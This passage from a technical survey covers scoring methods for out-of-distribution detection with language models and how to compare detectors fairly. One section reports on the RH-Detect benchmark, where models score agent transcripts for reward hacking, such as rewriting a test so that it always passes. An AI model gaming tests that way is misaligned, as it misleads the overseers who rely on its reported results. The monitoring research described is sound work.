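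FPR95 got worse for the two stronger models, even though their FPR at a TPR of 90% fell sharply. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a few poorly labelled ID images. One image labelled "chimpanzee" shows a toy, and GPT-4o suggested "monkey figurine" with a confidence of 95, which put the image at the bottom of the ranking. To accept 95% of the ID images, the threshold has to be low enough to include some of these poorly labelled images, and it then accepts many OOD images too. The threshold for accepting 90% can be high enough to exclude the poorly labelled images.

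InternVL2-76B's results with ReGuide fit this account. The model assigned 91.07% of the OOD images to a suggested class or to "none of these classes", leaving 8.93% in the ID classes, which is almost exactly its FPR at a TPR of 90%. It therefore seems to accept between 90% and 95% of the ID images as ID, so measuring FPR95 requires a threshold low enough to include some images that the model judged to be OOD.

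Kim and colleagues attribute the rise in FPR95 to poor labels rather than to ReGuide. This is only partly convincing, because the labels were just as poor before, and ReGuide made them matter by offering the model a more specific name. The program also removes only exact matches, so a near-synonym of an ID class can stay on the list and compete with it. Rejecting a toy chimpanzee may well be correct, but that depends on what the detector is for. In these results for GPT-4o, the original prompt is the better choice if the user needs a TPR of 95%, but ReGuide is much better at 90%.

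### Anomaly scores for text

In *AD-LLM*, Yang, Nian and colleagues (2024) applied stated confidence to text. In each of five datasets of news articles, film reviews and text messages, they treated one category as the anomaly. The prompt lists the normal categories and asks for a brief explanation followed by an anomaly score between 0 and 1. A text counts as an anomaly if it belongs to none of the listed categories, so this is OOD detection, with a higher score meaning that the text is more likely to be OOD. A second version of the prompt also names the anomaly category, which makes the task easier, but this information is rarely available when detecting unknown inputs.

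The table compares GPT-4o with the best of 18 conventional detectors on each collection. The conventional detectors trained on normal texts only.

| Collection | Withheld category | GPT-4o AUROC, normal categories only | GPT-4o AUROC, anomaly also named | Best trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | World news | 0.933 | 0.929 | 0.923 |
| BBC News | Entertainment | 0.957 | 0.992 | 0.973 |
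| IMDB Reviews | Negative reviews | 0.935 | 0.967 | 0.737 |
| N24 News | Food | 0.767 | 0.990 | 0.832 |
| SMS Spam | Spam | 0.794 | 0.986 | 0.940 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the language models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 consistently outperform the trained detectors. For GPT-4o, this is true when the prompt names the anomaly. When the prompt lists only the normal categories, GPT-4o beats the best trained detector on two of the five collections and DeepSeek-V3 on one. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the language models, since the best trained detector varied by collection and nobody would know in advance which one to pick. Even so, the evidence for zero-shot OOD detection is a good deal weaker than their conclusion suggests.

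Naming the anomaly in the prompt can help a lot. In N24 News, the normal list has more than twenty broad categories, including travel, health and style, and an article about food could fit several of them. Naming food as the anomaly raised the AUROC from 0.767 to 0.990.

The prompt may also have made the scores less able to distinguish between texts, because it included an instruction to use low scores when the models are "uncertain or think the text sample is **not** an anomaly". Under this rule, an obviously normal text and one that is hard to classify should both get a low score, though a useful detector would rank them differently.

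The order of the score and explanation also mattered. When Yang and colleagues asked for the score first, the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave every text a score of 0. Identical scores give an AUROC of 0.5 and an FPR95 of 100%, even if the model could have told some of the texts apart. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did not have this problem. Yang and colleagues report no FPR95 for any model, so their results don't show whether ties among only some of the texts affected the other models.

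### Stated confidence in newer models

In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the related task of detecting reward hacking, in which a model satisfies an evaluation without doing the intended task, for example by rewriting a test so that it always passes. Six language models read 5,021 transcripts. For each transcript, the models wrote their reasoning and then a probability from 0 to 100 that the user would want to flag it. The benchmark counts a transcript as flagged if the number is at least 50.

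Reward hacking is the positive class here, so the FPR is the share of clean transcripts that a model flags. It ranged from 0.022 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 0.353 for GPT-5 Nano. If we instead treat clean transcripts as ID and positive, the corresponding TPRs are 97.8% and 64.7%.

GPT-5 Nano's scores for clean transcripts were spread over most of the scale, so many were above 50. A higher cutoff would reduce false alarms but would not make the model as good as the others. Its AUROC, which doesn't depend on the cutoff, was 0.817, compared with 0.960 for the Gemini model.

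In other cases, a model ranks the transcripts better than another but has a worse FPR at the cutoff. Grok 4.1 Fast had a higher AUROC than Llama 4 Scout (0.960 versus 0.890) but also a higher FPR (0.094 versus 0.062), although Grok's figures leave out one of the six data sources. The FPR at a fixed cutoff of 50 depends on how a model uses the scale as well as how well it ranks the transcripts.

These results show that some recent inexpensive models can give scores that rank inputs very well. They don't show how well such models would detect OOD inputs, because the prompt in *RH-Detect* describes the behaviour to look for and gives examples of it. That makes it closer to Yang and colleagues' easier version than to a list of accepted classes. Accuracy also varied with the type of input. The four strongest models with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on two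 sources of long transcripts of AI agents using tools than on the other sources.

Other studies from 2026 suggest that coarse scores are still common. They test whether stated confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones, which is a different task from OOD detection, but tied scores limit the choice of threshold in the same way. On film reviews, Merdjanovska and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B used only eight confidence values, and more than half of its answers had a confidence of exactly 95%. When they rejected the least confident 23.6% of its answers, accuracy on the rest was 97.9%. To reach 98%, they had to reject 39.7%, because there was no threshold in between.

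The six models in *Rescaling confidence* (2026) did a little better, using 15 to 28 of the 101 values on the scale, though they strongly favoured round numbers. In *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026), the median model stated a confidence of 90 or more on 91% of the questions in the main test. The problem is worse in small models. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that 87% to 97% of answers had a confidence at the very top of the scale, so the ranking depended on the few remaining answers.

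A score can rank inputs well even if it takes only a few distinct values. Sun and colleagues tested 25 combinations of model and dataset. After their conversion, the stated confidence usually ranked the cases well, but it had only 1 to 13 distinct levels at which to set a threshold. Recalibrating the numbers so that a stated 80% means right 80% of the time doesn't add levels, because it moves the existing ones up or down without splitting them.

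A finer scale doesn't guarantee a better ranking either. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), three small models graded students' work and stated their confidence in each grade. GPT Nano used 36 different confidence values and had an AUROC of 0.757, while Claude Haiku used fewer and reached 0.857. Gemini Lite used only three and had the lowest AUROC, 0.678.

The score can also be coarser or finer depending on the task and the prompt. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5 Nano gave nearly the same confidence to every input on all three of their datasets, which left a single usable level. In *RH-Detect*, the same model spread its scores widely. An engineer using stated confidence for OOD detection therefore needs to check the scores the model produces with the actual prompt, especially how many ID inputs share the lowest score.

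## Scores from token probabilities, repeated answers and internal states

Stated confidence works with any hosted model, but it often takes only a few values. A score can also come from the token probabilities of the model's answer, from how often the model gives the same verdict when asked repeatedly, or from the model's internal states if its weights are downloadable.

### The log-odds of ID against OOD

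If the provider returns the token probabilities for the Cora prompt, where the answer K means "none of them", a natural score is the log-odds of the ID answers against the OOD answer:

$$S_{\text{odds}}(x) = \log \frac{\sum_{i=0}^{K-1} p(i)}{p(K)} = \log \sum_{i=0}^{K-1} e^{f_i(x)} - f_K(x)$$

Here fᵢ(x) is the logit of the token for answer i. The score is 0 when the model gives the listed topics together the same probability as the OOD answer. The second form of the formula is the energy score of the listed topics minus the logit for "none of them".

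The four invented papers from the earlier example have log-odds of 4.60 (faster training), 0.41 (learning theory), 0.32 (Bayesian training) and −1.99 (legal cases). 1 − p(4) ranks them in the same order, and a threshold of 0.36 on the log-odds classifies all four correctly. The log-odds have the advantage of ignoring any probability the model gives to tokens that aren't valid answers. They also spread out the scores of near-certain inputs, since probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99999 become 6.9 and 11.5.

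The formula needs to add up the ID probabilities. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, use the largest probability of any label as the confidence, which suits their question of whether the chosen label is right. That maximum would fail as an OOD score, because a confident "none of them" would rank as high as a confident "neural networks", and a paper that fits two listed topics would rank low.

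The log-odds come from the same request as the verdict, so they need no extra model calls. But they require token probabilities, which many newer hosted models don't return. A service that returns only the few most likely tokens may also leave out the token for K. Its probability can't be higher than the lowest one returned, but the exact score is unknown, and the ID papers the model is most confident about may be tied.

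In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) give good evidence that these probabilities contain information that is missing from the text. They asked models to rate each response in a pair separately, from 1 to 9. When they kept only the most probable rating, GPT-4o gave both responses the same rating in 17% of pairs. For those tied pairs, they averaged the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. In 72% of the ties, the average was higher for the response that people preferred, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

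### Labels made of several tokens

A single digit can label up to nine listed topics. With 150 classes, the answers 15 and 150 may begin with the same token, in which case the first token's probability doesn't identify the class. Class names can also share a first token, as "very positive" and "very negative" do in one of Cook and Song's collections.

The solution is to score the whole label. If label y consists of the tokens t₁, …, tₙ, its log-likelihood is

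$$s(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

and the log-odds become

$$S_{\text{odds}}(x) = \log \sum_{y \in \text{ID}} e^{s(y)} - s(y_{\text{OOD}})$$

The label should include the token that ends the answer. Otherwise, the score for 15 would also cover 150. This calculation needs the probability of every label, including those the model didn't choose. Hosted services usually return probabilities only along the answer the model generated, so in practice the user needs a model with downloadable weights.

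Each extra token can only lower s(y), which may put long labels at a disadvantage. Some researchers therefore divide s(y) by the number of tokens, although the result is then no longer a true log-odds. Cook and Song found that dividing didn't improve the ranking, with an average AUROC of 0.759 compared with 0.764 for the plain sum. They also found that scoring only the positions where the labels diverge kept the average at 0.764 and removed 92% of the model's steps on CLINC150, a collection of virtual assistant requests with 151 labels.

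Replacing the labels with single letters takes even less compute. In Cook and Song's tests, this left AUROC about the same but lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points. The numbers in the Cora prompt may similarly lower accuracy.

Another way round long labels is to ask a second question with a one-token answer. The software shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and reads the probabilities of the two possible replies:

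$$c(x) = \frac{p(\text{true})}{p(\text{true}) + p(\text{false})}$$

Researchers call this P(True). For OOD detection, c(x) needs the same conversion as a stated confidence, so that a confident rejection gets a low score. Asking directly whether the text belongs to any of the listed classes would be simpler, because it needs no conversion and only one request.

### What reasoning does to the final probability

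Reasoning before answering usually makes a model classify more accurately, but it makes the final token probabilities a worse score. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Reasoning's Razor* on safety classification, where the model labels a text "safe" or "unsafe". They let the model finish its reasoning, appended the start of the answer, and read the probabilities of the two labels.

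A classifier using a fine-tuned Llama model detected 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it, with the threshold set so that at most 1% of safe texts were flagged. If safe text is the ID and positive class, the FPR at a TPR of 99% rose from 60.0% to 86.2%. Overall accuracy improved with reasoning, so reporting only accuracy would have hidden the drop in detection.

Most of the scores after reasoning were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including those for wrong answers. In one example, a model that hadn't been fine-tuned for the task gave a harmless text a 9% probability of being unsafe at the start of its reasoning and 99% by the end. Wang, Zhang and Choi found a similar narrowing in GPT-4o's ratings. With ratings rescaled to 0–1, the average standard deviation of the rating probabilities was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 after one.

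Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested why this happens, using models that answer questions about images. They argue that the model has usually settled on an answer, right or wrong, during its reasoning, before it gives that answer. They measured how well the answer's probability ranks right answers above wrong ones with the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. On 3,900 questions, reasoning reduced the PRR from 0.498 to 0.141. When they hid every mention of the answer in the reasoning and recalculated the probability, the PRR rose to 0.475. Hiding the same number of random tokens raised it to only 0.210. This is strong evidence for their explanation, because the answers stayed the same.

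The uncertainty doesn't have to disappear, however. If r stands for one possible piece of reasoning, the probability of an ID verdict is an average over all of them:

$$p(\text{ID} \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(\text{ID} \mid x, r)$$

A single request gives p(ID | x, r) for only one reasoning r, and that probability is usually close to 0 or 1. The remaining uncertainty is in which reasoning the model produces, and measuring it requires running the model several times.

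Chegini and colleagues offer a remedy that takes less compute. They combine the token scores from two runs, one with reasoning and one without. The combination kept most of the accuracy gained from reasoning and gave much better detection at low false-alarm rates.

### Asking the same question several times

Suppose a user sends the same request n times and gets the verdicts v₁, …, vₙ. The sampling-frequency score is the share that are ID:

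$$S_n(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[v_t = \text{ID}]$$

Scoring by repeated answers requires only the text of the answers, so it works with every hosted model whose answers vary. *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (2025) treats each answer as an independent draw. Under that assumption, if the chance of an ID verdict is p, the share of ID verdicts among n answers averages p, with a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n), or 0.16 for p = 0.5 and ten answers.

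Ten samples allow only eleven scores, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and most inputs may get one of just two. A paper with a 97% chance of an ID verdict on each sample gets ten out of ten about 74% of the time, and one with a 99% chance does so about 90% of the time, so the score can't reliably separate them. The learning-theory and Bayesian papers from the earlier example have ID probabilities of 0.60 and 0.58. It would take about 4,800 samples of each to make that gap twice its standard error, while the log-odds separate them with one request.

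If a model gives the same answer every time it is asked about an input, that input's score is 0 or 1, which is equivalent to a hard decision. Low temperatures push scores toward these extremes. With two possible answers, a temperature of 0.5 raises a probability of 0.90 to 0.988. Cook and Song drew ten samples at that temperature. For their largest Gemma model, agreement between answers had an AUROC of only 0.515, compared with 0.763 for the same model's token probabilities on the same tasks.

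Agreement among five samples was also poor for ranking in *SCOPE* (2026), where models judged which of two responses was better. Its AUROC was at or below 0.5 in five of six tests, while a continuous score from the same models reached 0.68 to 0.81 with two runs per comparison. Taking the majority answer did raise accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points.

*Mind the Generation Process* (2025) makes a more basic objection, that a frequent answer isn't necessarily correct. A model that answers "3" to "1 + 1" in eight of ten samples gets a confidence of 0.8. Similarly, a model that always mistakes Bayesian papers for neural-networks papers will give them a perfect ID score. Repeated sampling reveals only errors where the model's answers vary. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to token probabilities, which would also be high.

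Repeated answers look more promising for models that reason, because each run can produce different reasoning, which is why Welch and colleagues recommend the method. On a set of visual mathematics problems, reasoning raised the PRR of agreement among ten answers from 0.345 to 0.684. But the results were different on their one pure classification task, naming the breed of a pet in a photograph, which is closer to OOD detection.

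| Score on the pet photographs | PRR without reasoning | PRR with prompted reasoning | PRR of a model trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.120 |
| Probability of "yes" when asked if the answer is correct | 0.709 | 0.314 | 0.538 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.525 | 0.264 | 0.223 |

Agreement among repeated answers was about half as useful when the model reasoned, and it was never the best score. Reasoning didn't improve accuracy on this task either. Turning reasoning off and using the token probabilities worked best for a classification task like this one. With the model trained to reason, the second question worked much better than ten repeated answers.

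The other drawback is cost. Drawing ten samples for each of Cora's 2,708 papers takes 27,080 requests, and a reasoning model generates its full reasoning for each one. Running the requests in parallel saves time but doesn't lower the cost.

### Token probabilities, stated confidence and sampling compared

Two studies from 2026 each compared these scores on a single set of classification tasks. Cook and Song used five collections, covering banking queries, assistant requests, newsgroup posts, film reviews and fact-checking. They tested 11 open-weight models without reasoning and left the two smallest out of the averages. Merdjanovska and colleagues used four collections: two of film reviews, one of questions sorted by topic and one of product searches. Both studies tested Qwen3-32B. The table gives average AUROCs.

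| Score | Cook and Song, nine models | Cook and Song, Qwen3-32B | Merdjanovska and colleagues, Qwen3-32B | Merdjanovska and colleagues, Qwen3-32B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the label | 0.764 | 0.772 | 0.623 | 0.529 |
| P(True) | 0.741 | 0.786 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Stated confidence | 0.658 | 0.703 | 0.661 | 0.659 |
| Agreement among answers | 0.569 (10 samples) | 0.581 (10 samples) | 0.573 (4 samples) | 0.622 (4 samples) |

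These AUROCs measure how well a score ranks correct labels above incorrect ones, not how well it ranks ID inputs above OOD inputs. CLINC150 includes an "out of scope" label, but Cook and Song treat it like any other class. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about OOD detection.

On average, sampling came last in both studies when the model didn't reason. It also used the most compute, with four samples taking four times as much as a plain answer, while stated confidence took 1.7 times as much and token probabilities required no extra compute. For the two Qwen 3.5 models, however, ten samples ranked the answers better than stated confidence did.

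Studies disagree about whether token probabilities or stated confidence is the better score. Token probabilities did clearly better in Cook and Song's tests and slightly worse in those of Merdjanovska and colleagues, even for the same model. The two studies used different tasks and prompts, and they also calculated token probabilities differently. Cook and Song compared the likelihoods of all the labels, while Merdjanovska and colleagues used only the probability of the generated label, averaging the log-probabilities if it had several tokens. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) describes similar disagreements in earlier work and shows that the better score can change with how researchers measure it, even when the answers are the same.

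With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B's token probabilities ranked its answers barely better than chance, while its stated confidence ranked them as well as it did without reasoning. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that stated confidence becomes better calibrated as a model reasons, although the models rarely state a confidence below 55%.

Merdjanovska and colleagues also combined the two. They asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 and replaced each written digit with its average under the token probabilities:

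$$c(x) = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d \cdot P(\text{tens digit} = d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \cdot P(\text{units digit} = d)$$

Combining stated confidence with token probabilities turned 8 distinct confidence values into 630 on one set of film reviews. Reaching 98% accuracy then required rejecting 28.1% of the answers instead of 39.7%. Average AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, so the gain came mostly from having more thresholds to choose from. The combination takes no more computation than stated confidence alone, but it requires token probabilities, which stated confidence was meant to make unnecessary.

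Some commercial services avoid that problem. Jev, a classifier from TypeSafe AI, returns a probability for each of up to 255 labels. In Cook and Song's tests, its AUROC was 0.801, compared with 0.802 for the best open-weight combination, which used a Qwen model with only 9 billion parameters.

### Distances between internal representations

All the scores so far are zero-shot, because the model needs only a prompt with the class names. With a model's weights, one can also ignore its answers and look at how it represents the input. The model turns each token into a vector and updates that vector layer by layer. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, took the vector of the last token as the representation z(x) of the whole text, and compared it with the representations of ID examples x₁, …, x_m:

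$$S_{\cos}(x) = \max_{j} \cos\big(z(x), z(x_j)\big)$$

A text scores high if its representation points in nearly the same direction as that of at least one ID example. Scoring a new text takes one pass through the model, without generating an answer, plus the comparisons with the stored vectors. The method doesn't require changing the model, but it needs ID examples, so it isn't zero-shot in the sense used here.

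Liu, Zhan and colleagues tested LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. In the far-OOD tests, the ID and OOD texts came from different collections, such as film reviews and factual questions. In the near-OOD tests, they took the banking or travel requests from CLINC150 and treated half the classes as ID and the rest as OOD. The table gives the FPR95 of the cosine score for the models without fine-tuning.

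| Model | Film reviews as ID, far-OOD | Banking requests, near-OOD | Travel requests, near-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.6% | 58.7% | 73.8% |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.5% | 51.4% | 73.0% |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.9% | 42.4% | 52.3% |
| LLaMA-65B | 0.7% | 20.0% | 7.6% |

Detection was almost perfect on far-OOD texts at every size, but these texts were fairly easy to detect. The collections differ in style as well as subject, and RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model, did equally well with newsgroup posts as ID. The near-OOD results are more relevant to a task like Cora, where all the papers come from one field. Only the largest model did well on near-OOD texts. Fine-tuning on the ID classes helped more than size did, reducing the 7B model's FPR95 to 14.7% for banking and 4.9% for travel.

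Liu, Zhan and colleagues conclude that cosine distance is the best detector they tried. Without fine-tuning, Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a text lies from the centre of the nearest class and allows for the spread of the examples, was about as good and sometimes better. Cosine distance has a clearer advantage when examples are scarce. With one example per class for fine-tuning and comparison, it reached an AUROC of 0.905 on banking, while Mahalanobis distance fell to 0.5 because spread can't be estimated from one example.

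Their explanation is that LLaMA's representations point in many different directions. The average cosine similarity between CLINC150 requests was 0.47 for LLaMA-7B and 0.999 for RoBERTa, so RoBERTa's representations barely differ in direction. This can't fully explain the result, since RoBERTa's cosine score still had an AUROC of 0.998 with the newsgroup posts.

The same study found that scores from token probabilities were poor without fine-tuning. With film reviews as ID, the energy score of LLaMA-7B had an AUROC of 0.368, worse than guessing. But the study used only the first token of each class name, and its prompt template contained the input but no list of classes. The prompt gave little indication that the answer should be a class name, so the result isn't evidence against log-odds from a prompt that lists the classes.

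Using only the last token's vector may also discard useful information. AP-OOD, by Hofmann and colleagues, learns how to weight the vectors of all the tokens. It improved detection in summarisation and translation, which have no class labels to score.

### Likelihood ratios between two models

A language model also assigns a probability to the input text itself, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. One detection method is to fine-tune a model on ID texts and reject inputs with a low probability. This can fail badly because a long text has more token probabilities to multiply, so its probability is almost always lower than a short text's. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, tried this method with newsgroup posts as ID and short film-review sentences as OOD. The AUROC was 0.008, meaning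 that the detector ranked almost every pair of ID and OOD texts in the wrong order.

They therefore compare the fine-tuned model with the base model it came from. With higher scores meaning "more likely ID", their score is

$$S_{\text{LR}}(x) = \log p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - \log p_{\text{base}}(x)$$

Suppose a long in-distribution (ID) post has a log-probability of −600 under the base model and −540 after fine-tuning, while a short out-of-distribution (OOD) sentence has −60 and −62. The short sentence scores higher under the fine-tuned model alone, but the log-ratio (fine-tuned minus base) is 60 for the post and −2 for the sentence. In the real test, using the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.008 to 1.000.

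The method needs one pass through each of the two models and access to their weights, or at least to their probabilities for the input text. It doesn't need class labels, but it needs enough ID texts for fine-tuning, so it isn't zero-shot. Changing the accepted classes also requires fine-tuning again.

Results on near-OOD data were mixed. With Llama 2 7B, the FPR95 was 2.3% and 2.9% on two collections of requests to virtual assistants, but 38.4% on CLINC150. An older method that used the class labels reached 9.2% on CLINC150. Zhang and colleagues suggest that labels help more when a dataset has many classes, as CLINC150 does with 150.

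The ratio also relies on the base model predicting OOD texts well, as it does ordinary language, but spam is often not ordinary language. On a collection of text messages, where spammers misspell words to get past filters, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.960 for the fine-tuned model's probability alone. On the Enron emails, the ratio was far better, at 0.991 against 0.721.

Short questions are harder still because they contain little text. For a model fine-tuned on mathematics, the ratio for the question alone had an AUROC of 0.21 against general reading-comprehension questions. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the fine-tuned model answer first and included the answer in the calculation. The ratio for the answer given the question raised the AUROC to 0.74. For a model fine-tuned on law, that ratio had an AUROC of 0.0045 on questions about everyday physical tasks, while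 the ratio for the answer alone reached 0.99. Only the ratio for the answer alone stayed above 0.5 in all of these tests, but it was not the best for the mathematics model. Choosing a formula thus requires testing on OOD examples, which the user may not have.

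## Comparing detectors at the same true positive rate

A language model that returns only verdicts has a single operating point, which a researcher can't adjust using its replies. In a matched-TPR comparison, the researcher therefore sets the score-based detector's threshold so that the detector accepts the same share of ID inputs as the model, and then compares the two FPRs.

### The matching procedure

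In a hypothetical test with 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD papers, the language model accepts 850 of the ID papers and 300 of the OOD papers, so its TPR is 85% and its FPR is 30%. On the same papers, a score-based detector has an FPR of 45% at a TPR of 95% (FPR95).

To find the matching threshold, the researcher ranks the ID papers by the detector's score and takes the score of the 850th from the top. In general, if the model accepts k ID inputs and S₍ₖ₎ is the kth-highest score among the ID inputs, then

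$$\lambda_M = S_{(k)}, \qquad \text{FPR}_{\text{matched}} = \frac{\text{OOD inputs with } S(x) \ge \lambda_M}{\text{all OOD inputs}}$$

Suppose 220 OOD papers score at or above this threshold. The detector's matched FPR is then 22%, against 30% for the model. Both accept 850 ID papers, but the model accepts 80 more OOD papers, so the detector is better at this TPR.

The model's FPR of 30% isn't comparable with the detector's FPR95 of 45%, because the detector accepts 950 ID papers at that FPR, 100 more than the model does. Any score-based detector can lower its FPR by rejecting more ID papers. Comparing the two figures would reverse the result, putting the model 15 points ahead, because it counts the model's wrong rejections of ID papers in its favor.

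The researcher needs only ID data to find the threshold, because the model's TPR and the ranking both come from the ID papers. The OOD papers are used only to count false positives. The same threshold therefore works for every OOD collection in a test, and the researcher can't accidentally tune it to the OOD inputs. However, each combination of language model and prompt needs its own threshold, since the TPR will usually differ.

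Matching also requires the detector's scores, or at least its full ROC curve, and many papers publish only AUROC and FPR95. Sometimes the FPR95 is enough. Raising the threshold can only remove accepted inputs, so the detector's FPR at a TPR of 85% can't be higher than its FPR95. If its FPR95 had been 25%, it would have beaten the model's 30%, but an FPR95 of 45% doesn't show which has the lower FPR at that TPR. For a model with a TPR above 95%, the detector's FPR at the same TPR is at least its FPR95, so the model does better if its own FPR is below the detector's FPR95.

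Tied scores can rule out an exact match. Suppose 830 ID papers score above 0.62 and another 50 score exactly 0.62. The detector can accept 830 or 880 of them, but no threshold accepts 850. The usual solution is to join the neighbouring points of the ROC curve with a straight line, which is how *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) constructs the curve from data. If "above" stands for accepting only the papers above the tied score and "with ties" for accepting the tied papers too, the matched FPR is

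$$\text{FPR}_{\text{matched}} = \text{FPR}_{\text{above}} + w\,(\text{FPR}_{\text{with ties}} - \text{FPR}_{\text{above}}), \qquad w = \frac{\text{TPR}_M - \text{TPR}_{\text{above}}}{\text{TPR}_{\text{with ties}} - \text{TPR}_{\text{above}}}$$

Here w is (85 − 83)/(88 − 83), or 0.4. If 200 OOD papers score above 0.62 and 50 score exactly 0.62, the matched FPR is 20% + 0.4 × 5%, again 22%. Reporting the two real operating points as well shows whether the result depends on the interpolation. The model's 30% is worse than both 20% and 25%, so the detector wins regardless of how ties are treated. If the model's FPR had been 21%, its win would have depended on the interpolation, because 21% lies between the two real points. The gap between neighbouring points can be very wide for a coarse score, such as a stated confidence with only a few values.

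### What happens if the model has to reach 95%

One could try to give the language model an FPR95 of its own. It would have to accept 950 ID papers, which means accepting 100 of the 150 it rejected. The verdicts don't rank those 150, so the only option is to accept two thirds of all rejected papers at random. That also lets in two thirds of the 700 OOD papers the model had correctly rejected. For a target TPR of t, the calculation is

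$$q = \frac{t - \text{TPR}}{1 - \text{TPR}}, \qquad \text{FPR}_t = \text{FPR} + q\,(1 - \text{FPR})$$

With t = 0.95, the share q is 2/3 and the FPR rises from 30% to 76.7%. The detector appears almost 32 points ahead, compared with 8 at the matched TPR.

Most of this gap comes from having no score. Fixing the detector's threshold at a TPR of 85% and discarding its scores would, by the same calculation, raise its FPR from 22% to 74%, even though its real FPR95 is 45%. *Decision Making with Machine Learning and ROC Curves* (2019) makes the general point that when a rule based on the inputs could reach the same rate, randomising only weakens a classifier.

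The 76.7% would be the right figure for someone who needs a TPR of 95% and can get only these verdicts from the model, though they would probably do better to try another prompt. The figure is close to useless as a measure of how well the model distinguishes ID papers from OOD papers.

### The area under a curve with one point

Random acceptance also explains the AUROC that software calculates from verdicts. Randomly accepting papers the model had rejected moves its operating point along a straight line to the corner of the ROC plot where it accepts everything, and randomly rejecting papers it had accepted moves the point along another line to the corner where it accepts nothing. With a true positive rate of 0.85 and a false positive rate of 0.30, the formula for two-valued confidence scores gives the area under these two segments as (1 + 0.85 − 0.30)/2, or 0.775.

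Since 1 − FPR is the share of OOD papers correctly rejected, (TPR + 1 − FPR)/2 is the average of the model's accuracy on ID papers and its accuracy on OOD papers, known as balanced accuracy. It contains less information than the two rates, and calling it an AUROC wrongly suggests that someone has measured how well the model ranks papers.

*ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor* (Muschelli, 2019) shows how much the area under the ROC curve depends on how ties are counted. Given one ID and one OOD paper, the model ranks them correctly only if it accepts the ID paper and rejects the OOD paper. If ties count as zero, the area is therefore TPR × (1 − FPR), or 0.595 for the model here. In Muschelli's example, the area is 0.604 if ties count as half and 0.364 if they count as zero. Most of the statistical software he tried gave 0.604, but one of two Stata commands gave 0.364, which would make a mildly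 useful test look worse than guessing.

If the verdicts came from a hidden score and a threshold, that score's AUROC could be anywhere between 0.595 and 0.955. A ROC curve never falls as the FPR rises, so the lowest possible curve through the model's point has a TPR of 0 until the FPR reaches 30%, and 85% from there on. The highest possible curve has a TPR of 85% up to that point and 100% after it. The figure of 0.775 is halfway between these extremes. Comparing it with a detector's full AUROC of, for example, 0.85 gives almost no evidence about which of them ranks papers better.

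Comparing areas under the ROC curve also puts the language model at a disadvantage. The score-based detector would get an area of 0.815 from its point at a TPR of 85% alone. Adding its point at 95% raises the area to 0.837, and more thresholds would normally raise it further, with no change in the detector. Muschelli suggests comparing the two systems' sensitivity and specificity (the TPR and 1 − FPR) instead, with the score-based detector at its best threshold. Matching the TPRs is a little stricter, because choosing the best threshold requires a definition of "best" and usually some OOD data.

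Li (2024) defends AUROC in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation*. In simulations covering 156 data scenarios, AUROC varied less than the 17 other measures when the share of positive cases changed, which Li attributes to its use of every threshold. This is a reasonable argument for AUROC when a detector produces scores, but it does not support an AUROC computed from a single threshold.

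Some published AUROCs do seem to be averages of a single sensitivity and specificity. *Screening mammography performance according to breast density* reports a sensitivity of 69.9%, a specificity of 77.6% and an AUROC of 0.74 for radiologists, and 67.1%, 93.0% and 0.80 for an algorithm with a fixed cutoff. Both AUROCs equal the average of the corresponding sensitivity and specificity. The separate rates are more informative, since they show that the two found about the same share of cancers while the radiologists had roughly three times the FPR (22.4% against 7.0%).

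### Matching on the false positive rate

The researcher could instead match the FPR and compare TPRs. In the worked example, this means lowering the detector's threshold until it accepts 300 OOD papers, an FPR of 30%. The detector's FPR is 22% at a TPR of 85% and 45% at a TPR of 95%, so its TPR at an FPR of 30% must be between 85% and 95%. Linear interpolation gives a TPR of about 88.5%, so the detector would accept about 35 more ID papers than the model for the same number of OOD papers.

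Matching detectors by TPR or by FPR always gives the same winner, apart from exact ties, because the ROC curve rises from left to right and a point below it is therefore also to the right of it. The margin can look very different, though. Here it is 8 points of FPR or about 3.5 points of TPR, because the curve is fairly flat in this region and a small gain in TPR brings many more false positives.

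Matching on the FPR suits an application with a fixed tolerance for OOD inputs, such as one where each accepted OOD input could do serious harm. However, finding the threshold requires OOD data, and a detector matched on music papers would need a different threshold for statistics papers. Matching on the TPR avoids this problem and follows the same logic as FPR95, so it is the better default for OOD detection.

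### Above or below the curve

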